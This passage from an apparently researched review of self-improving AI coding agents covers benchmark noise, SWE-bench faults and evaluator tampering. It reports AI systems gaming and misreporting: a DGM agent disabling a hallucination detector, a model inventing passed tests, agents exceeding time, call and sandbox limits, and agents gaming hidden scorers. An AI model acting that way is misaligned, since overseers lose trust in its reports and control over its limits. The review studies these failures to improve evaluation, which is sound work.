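Few of these studies measure how much one agent's score varies between runs. The leaderboard *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, hosted at Princeton, uses a 50-task subset that was also the basis for the DGM's choice of tasks. It lists two runs of one agent with Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 54% and 68%, a difference of seven tasks. The runs cost about $913 and $1,790, so their settings may have differed too. Even so, the gap suggests that when two searches finish two or three tasks apart, the difference may be due to chance. A seven-task gap is still much too small to account for the DGM's 30-point rise on SWE-bench.

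Gideoni and colleagues measured the effect of selection on scaffolds for AIME, a mathematics competition. Three automated methods each picked a best scaffold on the 2024 problems, with three attempts at each problem, and the researchers tested the winners on the 2025 problems. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for every method, but by only about 5 for a hand-written scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer. The hand-written scaffold also beat all three winners on the 2025 problems. Those problems are probably harder, which may explain the drop that both kinds of scaffold share. But the winning scaffolds also scored lower than the searches had recorded when the researchers ran them ten times on the 2024 problems, so part of their lead had been luck.

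The proposed remedy is to retest the top fifth of candidates more thoroughly before choosing one. This takes about half as much testing as evaluating every candidate that thoroughly. With this step, plain random sampling found a scaffold about as good as a ten-answer vote.

### Twelve runs and unseen tasks

Darzi and colleagues' twelve-run comparison, published in October 2026, scores the chosen agent on exercises that weren't used to select it. They use 16 Polyglot exercises to score trial edits, 64 to guide the search and choose the winner, and the other 145 for the final score. For HumanEval+, the three groups have 16, 48 and 100 exercises. Luck on the second group can still lead to the wrong agent being chosen, but it can't raise that agent's score on the third.

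Their own method tries to predict which edits are worth testing. It tests 96 trial edits and fits a formula that predicts an edit's score from its parent's score and from eight numbers that summarise the changed code. In each of 24 further rounds, the model proposes eight edits, and the loop tests only the one with the highest prediction. Darzi and colleagues compare this with a formula that uses only the parent's score and with the selection rule of the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which favours parents whose descendants do well. These are the average held-out scores, in per cent, with the standard deviation over twelve runs:

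| Version | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | GPT-4o, Polyglot | Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o, HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 57.4 ± 2.8 | 22.0 ± 2.5 | 82.3 ± 2.2 | 81.2 ± 2.3 |
| Best of 96 trial edits | 60.6 ± 4.3 | 24.2 ± 2.6 | 85.1 ± 3.7 | 82.8 ± 2.5 |
| Parent's score only | 60.4 ± 4.5 | 23.0 ± 2.9 | 85.3 ± 1.9 | 84.2 ± 2.7 |
| HGM selection | 64.0 ± 3.9 | 25.7 ± 2.9 | 86.5 ± 4.7 | 85.1 ± 2.4 |
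| Full formula | 65.2 ± 4.2 | 28.4 ± 4.0 | 86.6 ± 2.8 | 87.0 ± 2.7 |

The gain over the starting scaffold is real. For Claude on Polyglot, the full formula adds 7.8 points, about five times the standard error of the difference (this reference's calculation). This is the best evidence so far that searching over scaffold edits produces improvements that carry over to new tasks, though the gain is much smaller than the headline figures in earlier papers.

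The ranking of the search methods is much less certain. The paper gives 95% confidence intervals for four comparisons, all on HumanEval+. With GPT-4o, the full formula beat the parent's score alone by 2.83 points, with an interval of 0.65 to 5.01. The other three intervals include zero:

- 1.92 points over HGM selection with GPT-4o (−0.87 to 4.70)
- 1.25 points over the parent's score alone with Claude (−0.83 to 3.33)
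- 1.50 points over the best trial edit with Claude (−1.68 to 4.68)

The paper gives no confidence intervals for Polyglot. The 1.2-point lead over HGM selection with Claude is smaller than its standard error of roughly 1.7 points, so the two methods are effectively tied.

The spread also means that a single run is weak evidence. With a standard deviation of 3.9 points, two runs of HGM selection with Claude on Polyglot would differ by more than 4 points on average. Many comparisons between methods in earlier papers use only one run per method.

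All three search methods used the same number of tests per run, 9,280 on Polyglot and 8,496 on HumanEval+, where a test is one attempt at one exercise, but their use of other resources differed. On Polyglot, the model wrote at least 288 edits per run with the full formula, compared with 144 with HGM selection. The paper reports neither token use nor spending. Testing the 96 edits to find the best trial edit used only about two-thirds of the Polyglot test total.

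It remains unclear whether building edits on earlier edits helps. A direct control would have the model write 144 separate edits of the starting scaffold, test each on the same 64 exercises and return the best. This would use exactly as many tests as HGM selection. If the control scored as well, the search would not need lineages or an archive, and the gains would not be evidence of recursion.

### Reruns by other teams

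Darzi and colleagues' experiment also partly replicates HGM, whose selection rule gained between 3.7 and 6.6 points in the four settings. But their version tests every new agent on the full set of 48 or 64 exercises, whereas the original abandons a poor one after a few failures. The result therefore applies only to HGM's selection rule.

Wang and colleagues reran SICA and the DGM as baselines for their own system, and Liu and colleagues did the same with HGM. All three systems again improved on their starting agents. These gains are more credible because each team had an interest in its own system coming out ahead, and so had little reason to inflate a rival's results.

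In the reruns, searches of this kind usually found a better scaffold, but the size of the improvement varied. Each rerun changed the models, the starting agent or the budget, so none is an exact replication. The DGM originally gained 30 points on SWE-bench, but it gained only about 13 in Wang and colleagues' rerun, which began from a stronger agent and allowed fewer tests.

### Faults in the benchmark

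Most of the best-known gains were measured on SWE-bench Verified, which itself contains faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

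In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. About 82 tasks are faulty, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The true total may be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

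OpenAI also found that some of the problems had appeared in models' training data. For certain tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had thought almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description did not, apparently drawn from release notes in its training data. OpenAI now recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, although reviewers in a later OpenAI audit marked some of its tasks as broken too.

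Epoch AI, a research institute that runs SWE-bench Verified itself, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page about it. The institute had previously estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were faulty, and one of its earlier reviews called the error rate "relatively low".

The tests can also be too lenient. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed patches that had passed the automatic grader and would have rejected many of them.

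These faults have a limited effect on comparisons within one study. Tasks that no version can pass lower the scores both before and after the search, which makes the gain look smaller. If 16% of the tasks were impossible, a rise from 20% to 50% would be a rise from about 24% to 60% of the possible ones. The fixes a frozen model has memorized also stay the same throughout the search, so memorization alone can't raise its score.

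Memory can still add to a gain indirectly. If a model partly remembers a fix but its scaffold makes editing difficult, a better editing tool lets it use what it remembers. The score then rises by more than it would on private code the model has never seen. OpenAI's audit did not test what Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used in SICA's and the DGM's SWE-bench searches, remembers, so nobody knows how much memory added to their gains.

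Comparisons between studies are even less reliable, and a difference of a few points between papers means very little. Different models have seen different amounts of the benchmark, and different teams use different parts of it. By Simon Willison's count, 231 of the 500 tasks (46%) come from Django, compared with 153 of the DGM's 200 (77%). Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its machines. In February 2026, it also upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly although the models had not changed. The SWE-bench team warns that even results from two versions of its own standard agent may not be comparable.

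### A weak start

A search that begins with a poor scaffold can gain a lot by fixing obvious faults. The DGM's starting agent, which Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept simple, scored 20.0% with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After 80 iterations, the DGM's best agent solved 50.0% of the 200 tasks it was tested on. Anthropic, the model's developer, had already tested the same model in a simple scaffold with one prompt, a command-line tool and an editing tool, and it solved 49% of the 500 tasks.

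The two final scores are not strictly comparable because the task sets differ, but the systems' tools are also similar. Anthropic's editing tool already had the exact-match text replacement that the DGM's agents later developed. The search found a useful tool without a person specifying it, which is an achievement. But most of the 30-point gain reflects how far the starting agent was below a simple, carefully made scaffold, and the result gives little reason to expect a similar gain from a good starting agent.

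Searches that started with higher scores gained fewer points, but their starting agents also had fewer failures left to fix. Liu and colleagues' Mendel Gödel Machine, for instance, went from 68.3% to 78.3%. That gain equals 32% of the starting agent's failures, compared with 38% for the DGM.

### New scaffolds and new models

Over the same period, newer models raised scores on this benchmark by more than any of these searches did. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% in Anthropic's simple scaffold. The SWE-bench team runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal loop that offers only a command line, and Willison reports that Claude Opus 4.5 led that comparison in February 2026 with 76.8%. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, updated in September 2026, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with the same kind of agent. That is 48 points above the 2024 score, with little help from the scaffold.

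Part of that rise is probably not real progress either. If Claude Opus 5 attempted all 500 tasks, it failed 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers found faulty. It may have remembered the fixes or guessed what the tests required, or someone may have repaired the tests since the audit. In any case, the benchmark now leaves almost no room to measure improvement from a scaffold.

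Evolved scaffolds do help some newer models. Liu and colleagues moved the agents from their SWE-bench searches to DeepSeek-V4-Flash without further edits. That model scored 50.0% in the starting scaffold, 60.0% in the one from HGM and 66.7% in the one from the Mendel Gödel Machine. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained more, rising from 45.0% to 75.0%. Liu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 96.9% of the full Polyglot benchmark in an evolved scaffold, but without its score in the starting scaffold, that figure doesn't show what the evolution added.

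DeepSeek-V4-Pro's SWE-bench score rose from 45.0% to 75.0% as the search changed its scaffold, but Vals AI lists a version of the same model at 96.4% in mini-SWE-agent, which is a plain loop. Vals AI's version, labelled 0813, may be newer, and the number of tasks and the limits on time and tokens probably differ. Still, the 21-point gap suggests that even the evolved scaffold limited the model's score. If so, the search improved the score by removing some of the obstacles in its starting scaffold, rather than by giving the model an ability it lacked in a plain loop.

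A good scaffold can still matter on harder tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares Terminus 2, which offers only a command line, with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent:

| Model | Terminus 2 | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% |

The smallest model did slightly better in Codex than the largest did in the plain loop. OpenAI may have trained these models to work in Codex, so the scaffold alone may not explain the gap. In Terminus 2, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 roughly matched or beat the scores Anthropic reported. So the room for improvement depends heavily on the model. A search that starts from the best available scaffold for a given model would measure how much of that improvement automated editing can achieve.

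## What happens when a system can tamper with its own test?

Testing a winning version again on new tasks removes most of the luck in its score. It doesn't remove an error that an edit has built into the program, because that error returns on every run. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, separate the two. In their notation, a version $c$ gets the score

$$r(c) = u(c) + b(c) + \varepsilon(c)$$

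where $u$ is how well the version really does, $b$ is the evaluator's systematic bias in its favour, and $\varepsilon$ is luck. The loop has only $r$ to go on, so it keeps an edit that raises $b$ just as readily as one that raises $u$.

Suppose an agent solves 20 of 50 exercises, and its evaluator mistakenly leaves any exercise that crashes the program out of the count.

| Version | Crashes | Solved | True score | Reported score |
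|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 20 | 40% | 40% |
| Debugs its code more carefully | 0 | 24 | 48% | 48% |
| Stops with an error if the sample inputs fail | 25 | 20 | 40% | 80% |
| Also stops with an error on long exercises | 36 | 13 | 26% | 93% |

The only real improvement loses to a version that is no better than the starting agent, and that version then loses to a much worse one. This can happen without anyone noticing the fault. A programmer could even reasonably write code that stops with an error when a check fails.

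Zelikman and colleagues found a fault like this in STOP, their system in which a program that improves code is used to improve itself. One program returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the evaluator reported an accuracy of over 1000%. This would happen if the evaluator compared every prediction with every correct label and counted all the matches. The error was easy to spot because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but a fault that produced a score of 90% might have passed for a good result.

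### Why editable code makes this easier

A system that only submits answers can exploit a faulty test only through those answers. A system that can edit its own scaffold may also be able to change the logs that the evaluator reads, the limits on its time and attempts, or the scoring code itself. Later versions inherit the change. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how often agents doing machine-learning work raise their score by compromising the evaluation instead of improving the model.

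Selection can favour rule-breaking that starts out rare. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce STOP's limits on model calls and tests, most of the generated programs kept to them at first, but the improver selected the ones that ignored the limits because they scored better. The researchers also found that generated code disregarded its sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can do, in fewer than 1% of cases.

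Sakana AI's AI Scientist, which runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them, is an early example of a system trying to change its own limits. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that when some experiments ran over their time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it kept relaunching itself until a person had to step in. The developers had placed few restrictions on the code. The AI Scientist was not rewriting itself to become a better researcher, but the same behaviour would spoil a self-improvement experiment by giving later versions more time than earlier ones.

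*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected solutions from across machine learning, most of them told by the researchers involved. It concludes that machine learning methods often "give you what you asked for but not what you wanted". The cases were chosen because they were surprising, so the collection shows that such behaviour occurs in many fields but not how common it is.

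### False claims of tool use

The best-documented case in a self-editing system comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without using the tool, when its prompt contained a long history. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Sakana AI points out that the invented report then stays in the model's context, so the agent carries on as if its code had passed.

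Zhang and colleagues asked the DGM to fix this. They tested each version on three SWE-bench tasks and scored its logs rather than its solutions. A log received up to one point if it contained no invented tool use, and up to one more if every call to Claude used a tool, so the highest possible average was 2. The agent's scaffold put special markers beside real tool calls in the log. A detector searched for those markers in the model's own text, where their presence meant that the model had imitated a tool call. The researchers hid the detector from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

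In a run of 150 iterations, version 96 scored 1.67 without gaming the test. Its lineage first improved the records of tool use and then tried several repairs, such as deleting invented results from the model's text. Deleting them keeps a false report from misleading the agent, but it doesn't get the tests run. Version 114 reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits. It had stopped writing the markers the detector looked for, so the detector found nothing, but the model could still invent tool calls. A search that returned its highest scorer would have returned version 114, even though it had not solved the problem.

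The edit broke an explicit instruction, but it is less clear why the model made it. The edit's comments describe a switch to a "structured format" for the log, which is a kind of tidying programmers often do. The model may have disabled the detector by accident. The loop would reward the edit either way, so the danger doesn't depend on whether the model was trying to cheat.

The researchers found the problem because the DGM's archive keeps every edit and its parent, so they could see which lines were missing. A perfect score after two edits is also a reason to check the code. They might not have read the same edit in a version that scored 1.3.

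This case does not cast doubt on the DGM's main coding results. Those scores came from running tests on the finished code, so removing markers from a log would not have raised them.

### Moving the test out of reach

Keeping the evaluator outside the code that the system can edit is not enough to prevent tampering if the system can still edit the evidence that the evaluator reads. The DGM's detector was outside that code, but it relied on markers that the agent's own code wrote. A separate program that recorded every real tool call would have closed this gap.

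Hiding the detection code seems to reduce gaming somewhat. Zhang and colleagues report that agents gamed the test more often when they could see the code, though they give no rates. But version 114 appeared even with the code hidden.

Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a stricter setup for an automated research system. The company removed all the correct answers from the system's sandbox and made the system send its predictions to a remote service that returned only a score. The system still gamed the test. One likely reason is that each score revealed a little about the hidden answers. Limiting submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was extremely tight, at around 10 over hundreds of hours of work, which leaves a search with almost no feedback. Under any practical limit, the system used its submissions more carefully and returned to the same tricks.

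### Hidden scores in AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites a research agent, meaning an agent that improves other programs against a measurable goal. The agent sees a public score while it works on a task, then submits one solution. The system's outer loop grades that solution on private data and uses only the private grade to decide whether to keep a rewrite, so an agent should gain nothing by gaming the public score. Every version also has the same spending limit per task, which covers both its model calls and the cost of running its code.

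In an eight-day run, the system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that the company Weco AI had developed by hand over two years.

The researchers also measured gaming on a kind of task that the search had not used. The agents had to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and saw only how fast each kernel ran on its own. The researchers then put the kernels into complete training programs to see how much of the speed-up remained. By this measure, the starting agent gamed the visible score in 55% of 38 cases, a version from the middle of the run in 39%, and the final version in 32%. The human-built agent did so in 39%.

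These percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 cases for the three versions, and 15 for the human-built agent (our calculation). If the cases were independent, a drop from 21 to 12 would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The final version beat the human-built agent by only three cases, which could easily be luck.

Even if the drop is real, hiding the scores may not have caused it, because no comparison run selected on public scores. Srikanth and colleagues say they can't identify which rewrites were responsible. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that private data will decide the score, and that sentence alone, which a person could add to any agent, might have reduced the gaming. The agent also gained a rule meant to avoid lucky high scores, but when the researchers replayed the rule on past runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose.

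The agent's code could also affect its private grade. One task had a faulty scoring script that crashed on all its test cases if a single one failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. The agent that proposed the rewrites could examine files from earlier evaluations, which is probably how it found the fault. The researchers point out that the system repaired the test instead of exploiting it, which is reassuring, but the patch may also have given later versions credit for work that was scored as a failure in earlier ones. Better evidence comes from four outside benchmarks that had no influence on the run, where the final agent matched or beat the human-built one.

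### New tasks with the same fault

Held-out tasks, like the reserved practice problems in Fan and colleagues' weight-editing experiment, can expose an edit that helps only on tasks the search has used. They can't expose one that misleads the evaluator if the same evaluator marks the new tasks. Chen and colleagues show that, on average,

$$\text{measured gain} = \text{true gain} + \lambda\,\big(b_{\text{final}} - b_{\text{initial}}\big)$$

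where $\lambda$ is the extent to which the final test shares the bias of the one that guided the search. In the invented example, the version that stops when its sample inputs fail has a true gain of zero and a bias of 40 points. With the same faulty evaluator, $\lambda$ is 1, and 50 new exercises would again show a gain of about 40 points. An evaluator that counts crashes as failures has a $\lambda$ of 0 and would show none.

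Switching to a different judge doesn't always help. In one study that Chen and colleagues cite, a language model judged its own answers and accepted more and more of them, while the share that matched the hidden correct answers didn't change. Judges from other model families accepted the same wrong answers. An independent check may therefore need to use a different method, such as running the code or asking a panel of experts. If the loop can rewrite its own judge, scores from different rounds can't be compared directly.

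Many studies don't take the first step of testing on new tasks. Of 90 studies that call their own systems recursively self-improving, 60% report a test on tasks that played no part in selection. The true share may be lower, since a language model helped with most of the classification, and a person who independently classified a random sample found 45%.

### Reading and approving the edits

The DGM case shows that a log of every change can reveal tampering, but only after it has happened and only if someone reads the right entry. Tampering gets harder to spot as the program grows. Srikanth and colleagues describe the agents that AIDE² produced as complex and hard to interpret, and can't tell which parts improve performance and which are left over from earlier rewrites.

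Human approval could stop a bad edit before later versions build on it. The DGM evaluated its edits without human intervention. A reviewer who remembered the instruction about the markers would have rejected the edit behind version 114, but one who relied on the edit's comments might have approved it as an improvement to the log. None of these experiments compares a search with human approval to one without it, so they don't show how many bad edits reviewers would catch. AIDE² proposed about 12 rewrites a day, which people could manage to review, but a search that proposed thousands would need some way to decide which ones a person should read.

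### When a score counts as evidence

NIST, the US standards agency, writes that scoring functions must capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming or subversion by the models they assess. A score for a system that edits itself is therefore evidence of improvement only if the system could influence the score solely by doing the task. The same unaltered evaluator has to test the first and last versions and keep its own record of what they did and how much time and money they used.

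This requirement conflicts with the aim of letting a system rewrite everything, because the evaluator can no longer rely on any part the system can edit. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate the rest and halt it. The system could then change how it works, but people would still decide what counts as an improvement.

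## Do the results support claims of open-ended self-improvement?

A fixed evaluator makes a score easier to trust but limits what the score can show, because a system that passes every test cannot score any higher. The strongest claim about self-programming AI is that its gains could continue without such a limit. Zhang and colleagues come close to this claim when they describe the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) as a step along a path that "unfolds into endless innovation".

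### What "open-ended" means

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give the term a precise definition. A system is open-ended if an observer finds the things it produces, its *artifacts*, both novel and learnable. Artifacts can be aircraft designs, programs or strategies for a game. The observer studies the first $t$ artifacts and then predicts a later one, number $T$, with an error of $\ell(t,T)$. The system is novel if, for every $t$ and $T$, some artifact $T'$ that comes after $T$ is harder to predict:

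$$E[\ell(t,T')] > E[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if studying more artifacts, $t'$ instead of $t$, always makes the prediction better:

$$E[\ell(t',T)] < E[\ell(t,T)]$$

A television that shows random noise stops being novel once the observer has learned the noise's distribution. If someone keeps switching it to new, arbitrary kinds of noise, it stays novel but isn't learnable, because the earlier kinds don't help the observer predict the next one.

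Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, an agent that learns games in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, kept acquiring new skills for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off. Hughes and colleagues call such a system *finitely* open-ended, which is the most any experiment can show, since every experiment has a finite length.

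The definition is weaker than "endless innovation" suggests. The prediction error has to keep rising, but it may rise towards a limit, as in 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. The definition also doesn't require improvement, so a program that wrote ever stranger but useless code could satisfy it. Open-ended self-improvement therefore requires continued gains as well.

Other researchers use "open-ended" differently. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, cites a taxonomy in which self-improvement is "bounded" if each update is judged against fixed outside criteria, and "open-ended" if the system can also modify the mechanisms that govern improvement. This definition depends on what a system is allowed to edit, so even a system that can edit everything could soon stop producing new ideas.

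### A test for a system that edits itself

For a self-editing system, the artifacts are its successive versions. The definition requires that a programmer who has read the first 40 versions predict version 80 better than one who has read only the first 20, and that, wherever a reader stops, later versions keep getting harder to predict. A separate language model could serve as the observer, for example by guessing which of several candidate edits came next. Zhang and colleagues cite the definition but don't report such a test.

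Sheng's 2022 loop would almost certainly not count as open-ended. Its network proposes random changes to four numbers within fixed ranges, which is close to the static on a noisy television. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) does better, because its edits make sense in hindsight and often build on earlier ones. Whether those edits are novel depends on the observer. Edits that let the agent replace a single piece of text, or write several solutions and choose the best, would not surprise an experienced programmer.

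### How gains compound

Suppose a system's first gain is 10 points and each later gain is $r$ times the one before. After $n$ rounds the total gain is

$$10\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) = 10\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

for any $r$ other than 1, and $10n$ if $r$ is 1.

| $r$ | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 | approaches 20 |
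| 0.9 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 87.8 | approaches 100 |
| 1 | 30.0 | 100.0 | 200.0 | grows steadily |
| 1.1 | 33.1 | 159.4 | 572.7 | accelerates |

A system can be recursive and still have an $r$ below 1. Say each round makes the improver 30% better at finding gains, while the gains that remain are 40% smaller. Then each gain is $r = 1.3 \times 0.6 = 0.78$ times the last, and if the first is 10 points, the total never passes 45.5. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same two opposing effects as the "recursive gain" from better research capability and the "hardness" of the frontier. It also accounts for the delay before an improvement speeds up research.

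That delay matters a lot. If $r$ is 1 but each round takes half as long as the last, an unlimited number of gains fits into twice the length of the first round. Even steady gains will soon require more resources than are available if each round needs twice as many as the last.

### Why a rising curve cannot settle it

After three rounds, the totals for $r = 0.9$ and $r = 1$ differ by 2.9 points, which is less than the standard error of a single score on 200 tasks (about 3.5 points). Estimating $r$ by dividing the second gain by the first gives a standard error of roughly 0.9 (this reference's own arithmetic), so the estimate could easily be 0.3 or 1.7 when the true value is 1.

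Most of the few dozen versions are failures, so they provide much less data than their number suggests. AIDE² kept 7 of its 99 rewrites. Gains are also uneven. SICA, the coding agent that edits its whole codebase, improved by 20 points in one round. Even a smooth curve wouldn't be much evidence of open-ended improvement, because the early part of an S-curve looks like exponential growth. A score that doubles every round goes 1, 2, 4, 8, while a score on an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 can go 1, 2.0, 3.9, 7.5.

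Percentages make the problem worse. A system that starts at 50% and gains 10 points a round has to stop after five rounds, however good it is at improving itself. Worse, the value of $r$ depends on the scale. Take a system that triples its odds of solving a task every round:

| Scale | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96.4% | about 0.6, then 0.4 |
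| Logarithm of the odds (base 3) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Odds of success | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 3 |

The same history can look like a slowdown, steady progress or an explosion, depending on the measure used. So a claim of acceleration means little unless we know what is accelerating. The natural measure is the rate at which a system finds improvements for a given amount of computation. Tests that compare old and new improvers on the same program come closest to measuring this rate.

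### The case for extrapolating

The curves don't settle the question, so the case for expecting much more improvement has to rest on how the systems work. Zhang and colleagues point out that the DGM edits Python, a language that can express any computation. Its code is not confined to a fixed set of designs, as Sheng's network was to about four million. They did not have the DGM rewrite a model's training script because that requires so much computing, but doing so would allow the edits to change the model itself.

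A search may not find a program even if the language can express it. Zhang and colleagues address this problem with the archive, which they argue keeps any path to improvement "feasible given sufficient compute". Their argument depends largely on how much compute is sufficient. Suppose a breakthrough requires one particular edit to one of 40 agents, and the model proposes that edit once in 50 attempts. If the loop picks every parent equally often, it needs 2,000 iterations on average to find the edit. At the DGM's cost of about $275 per iteration, that single step would cost about $550,000.

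A third, newer reason for optimism is that *Hyperagents* made the improver itself editable, which removed a part that people had previously designed by hand. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the central challenge for such systems is verifying that an edit helps later cycles without shifting the objective or damaging what already works.

Zhang and colleagues also compare the process to science, in which discoveries lead to tools that lead to more discoveries. I.J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has a similar structure. But science is a poor example of self-sustaining acceleration, because it sped up while the number of scientists was also growing. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite evidence from fields as different as agriculture and semiconductors that steady progress has required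 ever more research effort.

Jeff Clune, a senior author of the DGM paper, is more optimistic. In an interview with Der Spiegel, he compared self-improving AI today to image generation before 2016, which was poor but improved dramatically within a few years. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, reports that Clune gives self-improving AI a chance of about 10% within two years and 50% within five. Clune knows the field well, but he also co-founded a company that has raised more than $650 million to build such a system. People made the improvements to image generators, so his comparison is better evidence for fast progress than for self-improvement.

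### What may stop the gains

The most obvious limit on open-ended self-improvement is that the model is frozen. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for an observer who can model that dataset, because the novelty eventually runs out. But they allow that such a model might recombine ideas from its prompt without end if something outside it checks which combinations are valid. A scaffold search does roughly that, so frozen weights don't rule out open-endedness in principle.

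The model's fixed weights are a more serious limit on performance. Suppose an agent fails 80 of 100 tasks, 50 because of faults in its scaffold and 30 because the model can't solve them. The search may make fast progress at first, but even with a perfect scaffold the agent would solve only 70. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a "growth spurt". In their version, a process has two costs and AI can reduce only one. If each is half the total, removing one only doubles efficiency, and the other then limits further gains. Changing the weights could raise this limit, but the weight edits described earlier started again from the original model each time.

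Human-written tests set another limit. POET, an older system that Hughes and colleagues discuss, evolved its tasks along with the agents that had to solve them. It too would level off once its agents could handle every terrain its settings allowed. Coding agents have a richer supply of problems because people keep writing software with new bugs, but someone or something still has to check whether each fix is right. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI, told Der Spiegel that verification is "the real gap" on the way to autonomous systems. He added that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

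Diminishing returns also make each further gain more expensive. If $r = 0.5$ and every round costs the same, each point gained in the fifth round costs 16 times as much as in the first. An experimenter may therefore stop long before the system has found all the improvements it could.

The 2026 survey by Wu and colleagues finds that no study so far establishes unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement, though this doesn't prove that such systems can't exist. The survey compares methods by whether researchers tested them independently, controlled their resources, checked for transfer and followed them over several rounds. The constraints it identifies are the quality of feedback, updates that interfere with one another and a shortage of independent validation. Better experiments could fix the shortage of validation fairly soon, but the other two constraints may be harder to overcome.

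### AI developers' own loop

A much larger feedback loop exists outside these experiments, in AI companies that use their current models to write code, run experiments and prepare training for the next ones. This loop need not involve a program that rewrites itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can run through a whole organisation of people, AI agents and computers, but that a larger role for AI doesn't by itself show that improvement is sustained.

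This loop avoids several of the limits above because each new model has new weights, and the companies keep adding computing power and writing harder tests. But because almost everything changes at once and thousands of people are helping, it is difficult to say how much of the progress comes from the AI.

Most of the public figures come from Anthropic and describe its own staff and models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

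Even a true eightfold speed-up in coding would speed up research by less than that. If coding took half of an engineer's time, making it eight times faster would make the whole job $1/(0.5 + 0.5/8) \approx 1.8$ times faster. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of the code Claude writes has already become the bottleneck.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index meant to measure how much of the company's overall AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. It led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February,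 and was fully autonomous in none of the areas measured. The company rated the work from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and plans to let outside evaluators check metrics of this kind.

The index rose sharply, from 1% to 26% in six months, but it measures who does the work, not how fast the models improve. Like a benchmark score, it also can't go above 100%, so it can't show open-ended improvement.

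Another of Anthropic's tests looks more like the self-editing experiments. Each new model receives code that trains a small network and has to make that code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. But people set the goal and trained each new model, so these gains don't show that one model's edits made the next one better.

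In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model was "not close to substituting for" the company's researchers and engineers. Anthropic also found that the model did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

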